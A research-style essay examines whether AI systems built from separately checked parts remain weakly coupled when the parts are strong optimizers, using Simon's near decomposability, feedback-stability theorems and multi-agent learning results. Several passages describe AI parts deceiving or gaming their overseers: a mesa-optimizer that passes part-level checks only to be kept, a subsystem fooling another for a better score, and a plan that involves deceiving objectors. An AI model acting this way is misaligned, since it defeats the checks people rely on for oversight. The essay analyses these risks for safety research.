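# Do decomposed AI systems remain nearly decomposable when their parts are strong optimizers?

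## What near decomposability is and why it is offered as a safety property

A system is nearly decomposable when interactions within each part are strong and interactions between parts are weak, so an observer can understand most of what one part does without looking at the rest. Herbert Simon gave the classic account in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), with examples from chemistry, firms and whole economies. Some proposals for safe AI rely on the same idea, often without naming it. Under these proposals, engineers would build powerful systems out of many limited components, each with its own job, and check the components one at a time. If the components barely affect each other, engineers can infer a good deal about the whole system from those separate checks. It is an open question whether components still interact this weakly when they are very good at finding high-scoring actions.

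In this report, a *part* is a component of a larger system with its own task, inputs and outputs, such as a translation model or a program that approves payments. An *interface* is the list of inputs, outputs and guarantees through which the designers intend parts to affect each other. *Coupling* is how much one part's behaviour changes when another part's behaviour changes. Coupling has to be measured, and it may not match the interface the designers wrote.

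### Simon's building

Simon describes an imaginary building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. At first, temperatures vary widely. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

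The heat flow can be written as a matrix whose entry in row i, column j is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. The entry is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no common wall. The matrix is called nearly decomposable because, when the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal and every entry outside the blocks is at most some small number ε.

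A toy version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. For simplicity every cubicle touches every other, and the rates are per hour:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The temperature gap between A1 and A2 shrinks at 2.02 per hour, halving about every 21 minutes. The gap between the two rooms' averages shrinks at 0.04 per hour and takes about 17 hours to halve, so for the first hour or two one can treat room A as if room B did not exist. After that, a single thermometer per room is enough, because room A's average responds only to room B's average.

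Simon stated two propositions about nearly decomposable systems. In the short run, each component behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each component's behaviour depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Simon and the economist Albert Ando had worked out the theorem behind these propositions a year earlier.

Near decomposability depends on ε being small. If the rate between rooms rises from 0.01 to 0.5, gaps inside a room halve every 14 minutes and gaps between rooms every 21, so there is no longer a period in which the rooms have settled internally but still barely affect each other. Simon therefore treats near decomposability as a strong requirement. Vanishingly few conceivable systems meet it, and the smaller ε must be, the fewer do. Yet Simon also holds that such systems are far from rare in nature, which calls for an explanation.

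### Where the weak links come from

Simon's best-known explanation is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of a thousand pieces each and are often interrupted by phone calls from customers. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten pieces, so he loses only the one he is working on when he is interrupted. If the chance of interruption is one per cent for each piece added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. In Simon's account, the complex things we find have stable intermediate forms because those are the ones that get finished.

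Chemistry suggests a different mechanism, based on atoms' limited capacity for strong bonds. Two oxygen atoms that join into a molecule use up that capacity, leaving only weak forces between molecules. In human organizations, the scarce resource is time. A person can hold only one conversation at once, and most roles take up hours, so nobody can be friends with large numbers of people. Each employee therefore deals closely with a handful of colleagues, and departmental boundaries work much like the walls between rooms.

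Engineers assemble AI systems from components that already work, as Hora would. But the parable explains how a system gets built, not how tightly its parts are coupled when it runs. If one wheel jams in a finished watch, the whole gear train stops, however the watchmaker put it together.

The two scarcities carry over less well to AI systems. A software component has no valence, and calling one service does not use up its ability to call ten more. The nearest equivalents are budgets of computing time and of context (the amount of text a language model can take in at once), and developers can raise both. Conversation is also less scarce, because an operator can run a thousand copies of a model in parallel, all sending and receiving messages. Simon had already exempted mass communication from the limit, since one speaker can address an audience of any size, and a message board that every AI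 agent reads is mass communication in this sense. So although these scarcities keep the links between molecules and between people weak, AI parts will mostly be weakly linked only if someone designs them that way and keeps them so.

### The argument from checked parts

Written out, the safety argument is short:

1. Each part has a bounded task, and a *part-level check* (a test or proof of safety that examines one part in isolation) shows that it behaves acceptably.
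2. The parts interact only weakly, and only through their interfaces.
3. Therefore the whole system behaves as the part-level checks predict.

Near decomposability is appealing largely because it reduces the number of cases to check, as another of Simon's examples shows. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly should expect to try about fifty billion billion of them. If the lock is faulty and clicks when any dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set each dial separately, and the expected number of tries falls to five hundred. Safety testing has the same structure. If ten parts can each be in a hundred relevant conditions, testers face a hundred billion billion joint conditions when any part may interact with any other, and a thousand separate conditions when no parts interact.

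However, this inference can fail even for heat. Suppose room A starts at 20 degrees, room B starts at 30, and room A must stay below 22. An inspector watches room A for two hours, sees it rise to 20.4, and passes it. Three days later it is at 24.7, even though the walls performed as specified and the coupling never rose above 0.01. Under Simon's second proposition, long-run dependence is simple, in that only averages matter, but it need not be small. The argument must therefore also assume that somebody checks the slow aggregate behaviour of the whole system, or that the system never runs long enough for that behaviour to matter. In a system of AI parts, the relevant aggregate might be total spending, or the gradual drift of a document that all of them edit.

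A second gap is that a part-level check covers only the inputs the testers thought to try. In a working system, many of a part's inputs come from other parts, so a change in one part can expose a connected part to conditions that nobody tested.

### Comprehensive AI Services

The fullest proposal of this kind comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI in terms of services, rather than adopting the common picture of a single self-improving agent with goals of its own. Rohin Shah's summary of the report, on the forum LessWrong, defines a service as an AI system that performs some task within set limits on its output, its resources and its running time. Drexler's example is a translation system, which takes in text and finishes its task when it outputs the translation.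 A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but it would not need plans for the future of the world.

Generality comes from the whole collection of services, which is why the proposal is called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). One of the services develops new ones, so a request that no existing system can meet leads to a new specialized system rather than a broader agent.

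Drexler's case for safety depends on separation. Development is separate from use, so a finished translator does not rewrite itself, and the system that runs is the one engineers tested. Testers can examine a component on its own, such as a model that predicts what people would approve of, without worrying that a surrounding agent has reasons to deceive them. Developers can also limit the information and computing resources that cross each boundary. These limits carry through the system because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, and they work even if nobody understands how a component works inside. Drexler adds that optimizing hard for a narrow task tends to remove abilities the task does not need.

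Drexler expects AI services to interact weakly because their tasks draw on largely separate bodies of knowledge. Specialists can learn and practise organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations in parallel, and managing a chemical plant requires only some overlap with each. For AI this is a better reason than Simon's scarcities, because tasks keep much of their structure whoever performs them, but it supports less than it may seem to. Drexler also cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sends fragments of text to a few small networks out of thousands. The networks came to specialize without anyone assigning them specialities. This is good evidence for division of labour but poor evidence for weak coupling, since the other parts may be unable to work without a particular specialist.

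Drexler's proposal supplements part-level checks with whole-system tests, competing designs, independent review and red teams (people or programs assigned to attack a design). Drexler also warns that services coupled together might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". Since no clear line separates agents from non-agents, he calls for further study of the conditions that would avoid such behaviors. Whether the parts would interact only weakly was therefore already an open problem in the proposal that depends most on that premise.

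Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* relies even more on structure. It attributes trustworthy results to the arrangement of roles, with rival proposers, critics and monitors, and does not require every component to be reliable. Checks on individual parts can therefore be less strict, but the parts must be more independent. If any given critic may be wrong, safety depends on the critics not being wrong in the same cases as the systems they criticize.

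In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai raised a hard case for the whole approach, in which a planning service is asked for a plan to cure cancer. The service is bounded, since it returns a plan and stops, but Wei Dai asked why that would prevent the plan from involving human extinction or the deception of anyone who might object. A human reader could reject such a plan, but a developer in a hurry might remove that reader and optimize the plans for machines to carry out directly. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan and not to the service, which ought to make them easier to find and fix, and conceded that it was hard to say why.

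Dai's case is difficult because the planner and the system that executes its plans interact only through the interface their designers wrote. They are still coupled as strongly as possible, because the executor does whatever the plan specifies. The planner could pass a check for producing effective plans, and the executor could pass one for following them faithfully, but the pair could still be dangerous.

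### Parts with aims of their own

In the same year, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) examined the problem within a single agent in *Embedded Agency*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI safety. An agent facing a hard problem has to split it and hand the pieces to sub-computations. They use the term "subsystem alignment" for ensuring that these sub-computations do not work against each other.

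Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that builds houses and starts up a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. The sub-agent ought to care about stairs in the context of houses, but giving it the entire goal would create a second house-builder inside the agent and defeat the purpose of splitting the problem. A part therefore needs a simpler goal than the whole has, and wherever the two goals differ, a capable part can achieve its own while serving the whole's badly. Demski and Garrabrant also ask how to get a subsystem to "do X" rather than merely convince the wider system that it is doing X.

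The problem is worse when a part is learned rather than designed by hand. Machine learning searches a rich space of candidates for a system that works, and for a hard enough problem the winning candidate may itself run a search with its own objective. Demski and Garrabrant call such a candidate a "mesa-optimizer". The outer process keeps it only if its objective serves the outer one on the examples checked, but the two objectives can diverge beyond those examples. A mesa-optimizer that could recognize the checking process might also perform well on the checks purely in order to be kept, in which case passing a part-level check would provide almost no information.

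*Embedded Agency* calls a design "robust to relative scale" if it does not depend on its subsystems being about equally powerful. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, fooling the first may be an easier way to get a good score than doing well. They admit that treating the two as separate agents with their own goals is not particularly realistic, but they give generative adversarial networks as a real example. In this method, two neural networks train against each other, and training can fail once one of them gets too strong. This is at least a reason to doubt that a harmless link between two weak parts stays harmless when one of them improves.

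### How a system is drawn and how it behaves

Commercial AI has since moved some way toward the services picture. Drexler's later essay describes multi-component systems as now dominant. The documentation for Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its Antigravity development tool, describes named agents that split a task and work in parallel while a verifier checks the results. This arrangement resembles CAIS, but the agents also coordinate on a shared message board, which departs from it. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) describes a similar mixture at the work-management company Asana, whose agents have scoped roles but share a memory.

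Simon found a similar problem in economics. The price of a commodity depends mostly on a few other commodities, so the economy looks nearly decomposable, except that consumption is strongly linked to almost everything. Simon had to amend the theory to account for this. A shared board or memory may also be strongly linked to almost every agent in a system, but that depends on how sharply the agents react to what they read there, which we can't tell from a product description.

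Other changes affect whether the parts are separate to begin with. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, faults it for neglecting foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many jobs. Two parts adapted from the same base model may share its errors even if they never exchange a message. Developers may also have to give up some performance to keep a system decomposed. Shah doubted from the start that a collection of services would keep up, because in deep learning, training one system end to end had repeatedly worked better than building it in pieces. Anthropic's *エージェントの構築* ("Building Agents", 2026) advises developers on when to use fewer subagents, the helpers that a main agent calls on, and how to move their work into the main agent's own loop. Developers who draw boundaries for convenience can remove them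 for the same reason, so a safety argument that depends on those boundaries has to give developers a reason to keep them.

Near decomposability describes how a system behaves, whereas *structural modularity* describes its design, including its components, roles and permitted connections. Simon observed that in human organizations the formal hierarchy "exists only on paper" and the real one has many relations besides the lines of authority. He also remarked that telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over great distances, so the location of parts is an unreliable guide to which of them interact. Either property can occur without the other. Dai's planner and executor are clearly separated in the design but tightly coupled, while a sprawling program with no internal boundaries may contain routines that rarely use the same data.

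### What makes an optimizer strong

Demski and Garrabrant count an algorithm as optimization if one can naturally read it as spending a good deal of computation searching for something with a high score. Two aspects of a part's strength as an optimizer matter for coupling. *Search breadth* is the number of options the part examines. *Responsiveness* is how sharply its choice shifts when the scores of its options change slightly. A *strong optimizer* is a part that is high in either or both.

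The breadth of a system's search does not determine how responsive it is to the systems around it. A program that lays out computer chips may compare millions of arrangements against a fixed specification and return the same answer whatever the surrounding systems are doing. A purchasing program that chooses between only two suppliers may move its entire order over a price difference of one cent.

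Breadth and responsiveness also change the matrix in different ways. Breadth can make a coefficient nonzero where the designers assumed it was zero, because a wide search may find an effect on another part that isn't described in the interface. Responsiveness increases the coefficients that are already nonzero, so a faint signal through a thick wall causes a large change on the other side. Heat does neither, and the walls in Simon's building fix the coefficients permanently. When the parts are optimizers, the coefficients depend on the parts as well as the walls.

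## When weak links can be ignored, and how strongly responding parts change that

In the 1960s, economists worked out how weak links of fixed strength, like the walls in Simon's building, must be before an observer can ignore them, and for how long. Analyzing parts that react to each other also requires theory from the engineering of feedback systems.

### The Simon–Ando theorem

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves like two simpler systems combined. One is a set of independent subsystems, and the other is an aggregate system with one variable per subsystem.

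Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, set out the theorem for systems that move at random between states. The list x(t) gives the probability that the system is in each state at step t. Each step multiplies this list by a matrix Q, so x(t+1) = x(t)Q. This matrix can be written as Q = Q\* + εC. Q\* has square blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so under Q\* alone the groups of states never affect each other. C adds the links between groups, and the small number ε sets their strength.

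A matrix of this kind has a set of characteristic patterns, and each step multiplies each pattern by a fixed factor. Under Q\*, each group has one pattern with a factor of exactly 1, which never fades, and all its other patterns die away. Raising ε a little above zero changes the factors only slightly. One factor stays at 1, and its pattern is the final equilibrium of the whole system. The others that were 1 drop just below it, so their patterns fade very slowly. The remaining patterns fade about as fast as before.

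This gap between slow and fast patterns produces four stages:

1. Until a time T1, each group is settling internally, almost as if it were alone.
2. Between T1 and T2, every group has settled, and the links between groups have had no noticeable effect.
3. Between T2 and T3, the groups drift towards a common equilibrium, while the proportions inside each group barely change.
4. After T3, the whole system has settled.

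T1 hardly depends on ε, but T2 grows without limit as ε shrinks. Weak enough links therefore always leave a period in which the groups have settled and still look independent. The proportions inside each group stay roughly constant even after that period ends, so one number per group is enough to describe the long run. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the early settling in terms of the matrix. As the steps accumulate, the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical, so it no longer matters where in its group the system started.

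### Two rooms with facing cubicles

This example again has two rooms of two cubicles, but each cubicle now touches only the other cubicle in its room and the cubicle facing it across the wall between the rooms. Heat flows at rate 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and at rate g per hour between facing cubicles. The temperature of cubicle A1 changes at the rate (A2 − A1) + g(B1 − A1), and the other three follow the same rule.

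This building has four patterns. The overall average never changes, so its decay rate is 0. The difference between the two rooms' averages decays at a rate of 2g. If A1 is warmer than A2, and B1 is warmer than B2 by the same amount, facing cubicles match and no heat crosses the wall, so this pattern decays at a rate of 2. If the warm cubicles are A1 and B2 instead, heat also crosses the wall, and the rate rises to 2 + 2g.

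Suppose A1 starts at 24 degrees, A2 at 16, and both cubicles in room B at 30. An observer who ignores room B would predict that room A's average stays at 20. Allow this observer an error of one degree:

| | g = 0.01 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rates per hour | 0, 0.02, 2, 2.02 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Gap inside room A falls to 1 degree (T1) | 62 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Room A's average has moved 1 degree (T2) | 11 hours | 13 minutes |
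| Gap between the rooms falls to 1 degree (T3) | 115 hours | 2.3 hours |

With g = 0.01, room A settles in about an hour and the prediction holds for another ten hours. With g = 0.5, the prediction fails before room A settles, so the observer can never treat room A as settled and separate. The rates 0, 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced, so no gap separates fast behaviour from slow.

### How weak is weak enough

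Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, pointed out that "sufficiently weak" has no meaning until someone chooses a standard of accuracy. If the observer in the example tolerates an error of only a tenth of a degree, room A takes more than two hours to settle, but its average drifts by that much in one hour. The link of 0.01 that looked negligible is then too strong, and g would have to fall below about 0.005. A safety case therefore has to set the tolerable error according to the harm in question. A coupling with a negligible effect on a system's average speed may still have too large an effect on the chance that it sends a payment twice.

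Courtois (1975) showed in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* that the accuracy of the approximation depends on ε, the greatest degree of coupling between groups, and on each group's conditioning and indecomposability. Conditioning is roughly how far a group's own settled pattern shifts when its entries change slightly, and indecomposability is how far the group is from splitting into smaller groups. Courtois also gave a procedure for computing estimates to order ε².

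The internal properties matter because a group that nearly splits in two takes a long time to settle. Suppose g stays at 0.01 but someone insulates the partition inside each room, so that heat flows between room-mates at only 0.02. The decay rates become 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. These are the rates for g = 0.5 divided by fifty, so the building is as far from near decomposability as it was at g = 0.5, only slower. When a part's own components stop constraining each other, the part no longer settles before outside influences reach it, and an engineer who measures only the traffic between parts can miss this.

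Courtois's earlier report measures the links between groups in random systems by each group's *cohesiveness*, the long-run chance that the system stays inside the group at the next step, given that it has stayed there so far. Near decomposability requires every group's cohesiveness to be close to 1. But a group can meet this requirement and still settle slowly inside, like the rooms with insulated partitions.

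Courtois also described an extension, which Ando and Fisher proved, to systems with strong links in one direction and only weak feedback in the other. An analyst can still ignore the weak feedback in the short run. Dai's planner and executor have roughly this form if the executor's results rarely reach the planner, so one can study the planner by itself and then the executor with the plans taken as given. This makes the pair easier to analyse but doesn't make it safer, because a dangerous plan would still strongly affect what the executor does.

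In 1962, Fisher and Ando knew the theorems to hold only for linear systems, in which doubling every disturbance doubles every effect, and for one class of nonlinear systems. Optimizers are rarely linear. For example, the purchasing program that moves its whole order over one cent doesn't change the order until the price gap changes sign. For parts like these, the theorems are a guide to what to look for, but they don't guarantee that weak links can be ignored.

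### Parts that respond to each other

In a simple example, two trading programs each place more orders when the other does. The first sets its activity to x = k(1 + 0.05y), where y is the second's activity and k is each program's responsiveness. The second follows the same rule with x and y swapped. The strength of the link is 0.05, which corresponds to the wall.

With nothing coming from the other, each program sets its activity to k. Running together, they settle where x = y = k/(1 − 0.05k):

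| Responsiveness k | Activity alone | Activity together | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 19 | 380 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 20 | no settled level | 1 |

At k = 10, both programs might start at 10. Each responds to the other's 10 by moving to 15, then to 17.5 and 18.75, halving the distance to 20 each round. At k = 20, they start at 20 and move to 40, 60 and 80, adding 20 each round without limit. When k is above 20, each step is bigger than the one before.

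The link is 0.05 in every row, but the coupling, 0.05k, rises from 0.1 to 1 down the table. Examining only the link would therefore not reveal any difference between the rows.

Testing one program alone also becomes less reliable as k rises. At k = 2, a program run alone has an activity of 2, which is within about ten per cent of its level in the joint system. At k = 10, its activity alone is half its level in the joint system. If the developers then raise k from 10 to 19 in both programs, activity slightly less than doubles in the isolated test but rises nineteenfold in the joint system.

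### Loop gain

The last column of the table gives the *loop gain*, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied by the time it has passed through other parts and returned to where it began. If something outside raises the first program's activity by 1, the second responds by moving 0.05k, and the first then moves a further 0.05k times that, so the disturbance returns multiplied by (0.05k)². At k = 10 the successive returns are 0.25, 0.0625 and so on, and the first program's activity ends up 1.33 higher. At k = 19 it ends up about 10 higher.

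Because the loop gain multiplies the two responses together, one weakly responding part can keep a loop stable. If one program has k = 2, the other can go as high as 200 before the loop gain reaches 1. A change to only one program can also raise the loop gain. Two programs at k = 10 are comfortably stable together, but raising one to 40 brings the loop gain to 1, even though whoever is responsible for the other program has no new version to test.

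Engineers have a general theorem for this, now called the *small-gain theorem*. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, proved that if the gain around an open loop is less than one, the closed loop is bounded, meaning that limited disturbances produce limited responses. Gain is the largest ratio of the size of a part's output to the size of its input. The theorem does not require the parts to be linear or their behaviour to stay fixed over time, so it applies much more widely than the Simon–Ando theorem. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extended it to networks of more than two parts.

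The theorem offers limited reassurance because a bounded response can still be enormous, as the 380 at k = 19 shows. Applying it also requires knowing each part's gain over every input that could arise. A designer can calculate that for an amplifier, but nobody knows it for a large learned model, and testing can establish only that the gain is at least the highest value found so far.

Loop gain also makes timing harder to use as evidence of weak coupling. Suppose each program moves towards its target level at a rate of 1 per hour. At k = 19, a disturbance that raises both programs together fades at 0.05 per hour, while a disturbance that raises one and lowers the other fades at 1.95 per hour. The building with g = 0.01 has a similarly wide gap between fast and slow rates, but for the opposite reason. Its slow pattern is a difference between rooms that persists because the links are weak,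 whereas the programs' slow pattern is a shared movement that persists because each program strongly reinforces the other. An observer who saw only the gap in rates could easily conclude, wrongly, that the programs were weakly coupled.

Courtois found this sort of instability in time-sharing computers, where many users' programs take turns on one processor. Computers of the period held programs in a hierarchy of fast and slow memory, which Courtois argued is nearly decomposable by nature. That structure makes the machine easy to analyse, but it did not keep it stable. The processor's efficiency varies with the number of programs sharing it. In one regime, a temporary build-up of waiting jobs dies away, but in another it changes the balance between arriving and completed work in a way that makes the build-up worse. Past a critical load, response times rise more than proportionally.

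### From stability to safety

In *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026) adapted the small-gain theorem from stability to safety. Safe subsystems do not in general guarantee that the connected system is safe, so they ask what further conditions are needed.

The motivating case is a group of mobile robots that must avoid obstacles and each other. Each robot follows its commanded velocity plus a repulsive term that acts like a spring under compression. The term pushes the robot away only when something comes within a set distance, and pushes harder the closer it gets. Disturbances can spread between robots because one that backs away from an obstacle can come close to a second, which backs away in turn and may end up near another obstacle.

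Wang and Liu's group give each safety requirement a number that is negative when there is a shortfall, such as too little clearance from an obstacle. When one requirement falls short, a gain function puts an upper limit on the shortfall this can cause in another. They prove that the whole system is safe, apart from the effects of its starting position and outside disturbances, if a shortfall that passes around every cycle of requirements comes back smaller than it began. Systems with no cycles meet this condition automatically, though a shortfall at the top of a chain can still cause a large one further down.

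The condition applies only to shortfalls, so the robots can react to each other as strongly as they like while they all have plenty of room. This suggests that decomposed systems in general may tolerate strong coupling during ordinary operation if their parts respond mildly to each other near the point of danger. The robots' controller achieves this with a factor between 0 and 1 that makes each robot push away from other robots less strongly than from obstacles. To use the condition, people must be able to express as a number how close the system is to danger. They can do this for the distance between two robots, but not yet for deception.

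### Parts that learn from each other

Unlike the trading programs, which follow a fixed rule, many AI parts adjust their behaviour based on what has worked. For simple learners, one result closely resembles a limit on loop gain.

In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) studied agents that each interact only with their neighbours on a network. Every agent keeps a running score for each of its actions and picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T), where T is its exploration rate. A low T makes the agent respond strongly to small differences in score. If an agent is choosing between two suppliers and one scores 0.1 higher, the agent picks that one 52.5 per cent of the time when T = 1 and more than 99.99 per cent of the time when T = 0.01.

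They proved that the agents converge to a single stable outcome if every agent's T is greater than its *influence bound* times its number of neighbours. The influence bound is the most that a change in one neighbour's action can alter the payoff of any of the agent's actions. Dividing by T gives a condition of the same form as the small-gain theorem, in which the product of the influence bound, the number of neighbours and the sharpness of response (1/T) must stay below one.

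The condition depends on how many others each agent interacts with, not on the total number of agents. If the influence bound is 1, agents in a ring need T above 2 whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. If each of a hundred agents interacts with all the others, they need T above 99, which makes their choices almost random. A message board that every agent reads moves a system from the ring towards this fully connected arrangement. Agents that explore a lot are less responsive, but they keep taking actions they have already found to be worse. Hussain and colleagues therefore give a procedure for lowering the exploration rates as far as stability allows.

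The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learners that violate it may still settle, though other work suggests that many will not. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) simulated learning in games with random payoffs and found that learning fails to settle in a wider range of settings as the number of players grows. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) studies models whose predictions change the data they learn from next. It proves that, with two-dimensional models and a fixed learning rate, chaos follows once enough agents take part, however small the rate is, so a small learning rate is no substitute for limiting the agents' combined influence.

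*Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) shows that a class of learners can behave chaotically even when they adjust their learning rates as they go, and that the chaotic regions are broader when the rates level off at higher values. All these learners are simple mathematical rules for playing repeated games, far simpler than a language model that reads other agents' messages. The results are a warning that parts that respond strongly to each other can behave chaotically, but they can't be used to forecast how any particular system will behave.

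### Capability, damping and ceilings

The model of the two trading programs takes k as given. Because k doesn't measure capability, not every improvement in AI pushes decomposed systems towards instability. The chip-layout program has a k of zero with respect to its neighbours. A crude alarm that shuts down a factory at a threshold has almost no capability, but its k is enormous at that threshold.

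One kind of improvement does raise k, however. Suppose a program scores x(1 + 0.05y) from activity x, minus a penalty of x²/(2k). Its net score is highest at x = k(1 + 0.05y), so halving the penalty for each level of activity doubles k and makes the program twice as responsive. A part that can act on any opportunity with a smaller penalty will therefore respond more to its neighbours, as long as their behaviour affects the score it gets from acting. Getting better at forecasting a fixed target need not have this effect.

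The sign of the response matters as well. A strong optimizer may work to cancel disturbances, as a good thermostat does. Suppose the second program reduces its activity when the first is busy, so that y = k(1 − 0.05x), while the first program's rule stays the same. At k = 10 they now settle at 12 and 4, where before both reached 20. Even at k = 20 there is a settled level, at 20 and 0. The small-gain theorem does not account for signs, so it can fail to certify a stable system. Hussain and colleagues similarly found that learning agents converge at any exploration rate above zero if every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game.

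This kind of damping depends on prompt reactions. At k = 20, a disturbance dies away if the two programs adjust smoothly, but if each responds only to what the other did in the previous round, a disturbance of 1 returns as −1, then as 1 again, and never fades. Beyond k = 20 it grows. The engineer Hendrik Bode discovered another limit on damping. In a broad class of linear feedback systems, suppressing disturbances at some frequencies necessarily amplifies them at others. A controller that holds a system's daily spending steady might therefore make its minute-by-minute spending more erratic, and the system would still pass a test that measured only daily totals.

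Real programs also can't place infinitely many orders, so the pair at k = 20 would climb until something stopped them. If each can do at most 50 units, both rise to 50 and stay there, and the system is then stable in the sense used in Zames's theorem. If a tester then lowers one program from 50 to 45, the other doesn't move, because its rule still gives a number above 50. The coupling measured at that point is zero, and the two programs look independent because each has already driven the other to its limit.

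Parts with ceilings do not always settle down either. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) simulated two players with two actions each, whose probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. When the players responded weakly to differences in payoff, play converged to a fixed point. At other settings, it cycled or became chaotic. This behavior is harder to test for safety than runaway growth, because a short test covers only part of a long, irregular path.

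### Modular interdependency

Weak links can also matter a great deal in a system that does settle. Watson and Pollack's *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems* gives a small example with four genes, A, B, C and D, in two modules, AB and CD. Each gene is either high (1) or low (0) and has ten incoming connections: four from itself, four from its partner in the module and one from each gene in the other module. At each step, a gene becomes high with a probability equal to the share of its connections that come from high genes.

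They defined the stability of a module's configuration as the chance that neither of its genes changes at the next step. For module AB it depends on the state of CD:

| Configuration of AB | CD = 00 | CD = 01 | CD = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 01 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 11 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 |

The links inside modules AB and CD are four times as strong as the links between them. Yet the most stable configuration of AB is 00 when CD is 00 and 11 when CD is 11, so the best state for one module flips completely with the state of the other. This dependence is limited, because 01 and 10 are never best, whatever state the other module is in.

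Watson and Pollack measure this by comparing C, the number of configurations a module can take, with C′, the number that are best in at least one context. In the example, C is 4 and C′ is 2. If C′ equals 1, the module is *separable*, and its best configuration can be found without considering anything outside it. If C′ equals C, examining the module alone cannot rule out any configuration. They call the cases in between *modular interdependency*.

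Both of Simon's propositions hold in this system, as Watson and Pollack argue. The other module acts only through its proportion of high genes, which is an aggregate, and the strong internal links govern the rapid changes. The short-run independence is loose, because a fifth of each gene's connections come from outside its module. Weak links still matter here, although people often infer from the propositions that they don't. Simon's first proposition concerns how quickly one part's behaviour affects another's, and it doesn't determine which state of a part is best.

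That distinction disappears when a part is a strong optimizer. Suppose the internal links are forty times as strong as the external ones. With CD at 11, the stability of 00 is 0.95 and that of 11 is 1, so genes that follow the voting rule would take a long time to switch from 00 to 11. But if module AB adopts whichever configuration scores highest, it switches as soon as CD does, and it would do the same if the internal links were a million times stronger. Simon's first proposition then fails at any link strength above zero, because the optimizer turns a tiny difference in score into a complete change of behaviour. His second still holds, because AB responds only to the number of high genes in CD.

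This extreme sensitivity arises because 00 and 11 would tie if the module were alone. Many parts will not face such a close choice, but ties and near-ties may be common in parts that have several good ways to do a job, such as a coding agent that could follow either of two conventions.

Checking parts separately is still useful under modular interdependency. Watson and Pollack modify Simon's faulty safe so that each of the ten dials clicks at n settings, only one of which is correct. With n = 2, a burglar can find the clicking settings dial by dial in at most a thousand tries. That leaves 1,024 combinations to test on the whole lock, compared with a hundred billion billion for a lock without the fault. Listening to single dials can't show which of the 1,024 is right. By analogy, testers who check parts separately could rule out most of what each part might do, but they would still need to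 test the remaining combinations together.

Improving the parts separately is harder. Watson and Pollack scored the four-gene configurations for evolutionary fitness, giving 12 points to 0000 and 1111 and 8 to 0011. In 0011 each module is internally consistent, but the two don't match. Changing any single gene lowers the score to 6, so a process that accepts only small improvements stays stuck there. Watson reports in *Hierarchical Module Discovery* that for larger systems of this kind, with N genes, any method based on mutation alone needs at least about 2^(N/2) steps to find the best configuration. A method that exchanged whole blocks of genes needed fewer than roughly N²(log N)² steps, as long as genes that depended on each other sat close together. A developer who tunes two mismatched agents by small steps, keeping each change only if the system's score goes up, faces the same problem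 as the mutation-only methods. To get unstuck, the developer would have to replace one agent's whole way of working at once, and someone would first have to notice that the agents don't fit together even though each passes its own checks.

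## How search inside one part finds effects the interface does not list

Watson and Pollack deliberately built the weak links between modules AB and CD. A part that searches widely can also affect its neighbours through an *unlisted channel*, a route the interface does not list, such as timing, shared hardware or shared training data. It can do this without any information about its neighbours, just by trying many options and keeping the one that scores highest.

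### What comes along with a high score

Suppose one part of a system schedules its own computing jobs. It generates timetables at random, scores each by how quickly its own jobs finish, and runs the best one. The timetables also differ in how long they make a neighbouring part wait for shared memory. Neither the interface nor the score covers this waiting time. But if timetables that finish early tend to take slightly more of the memory, the winning timetable will, on average, delay the neighbour more than a randomly chosen one would.

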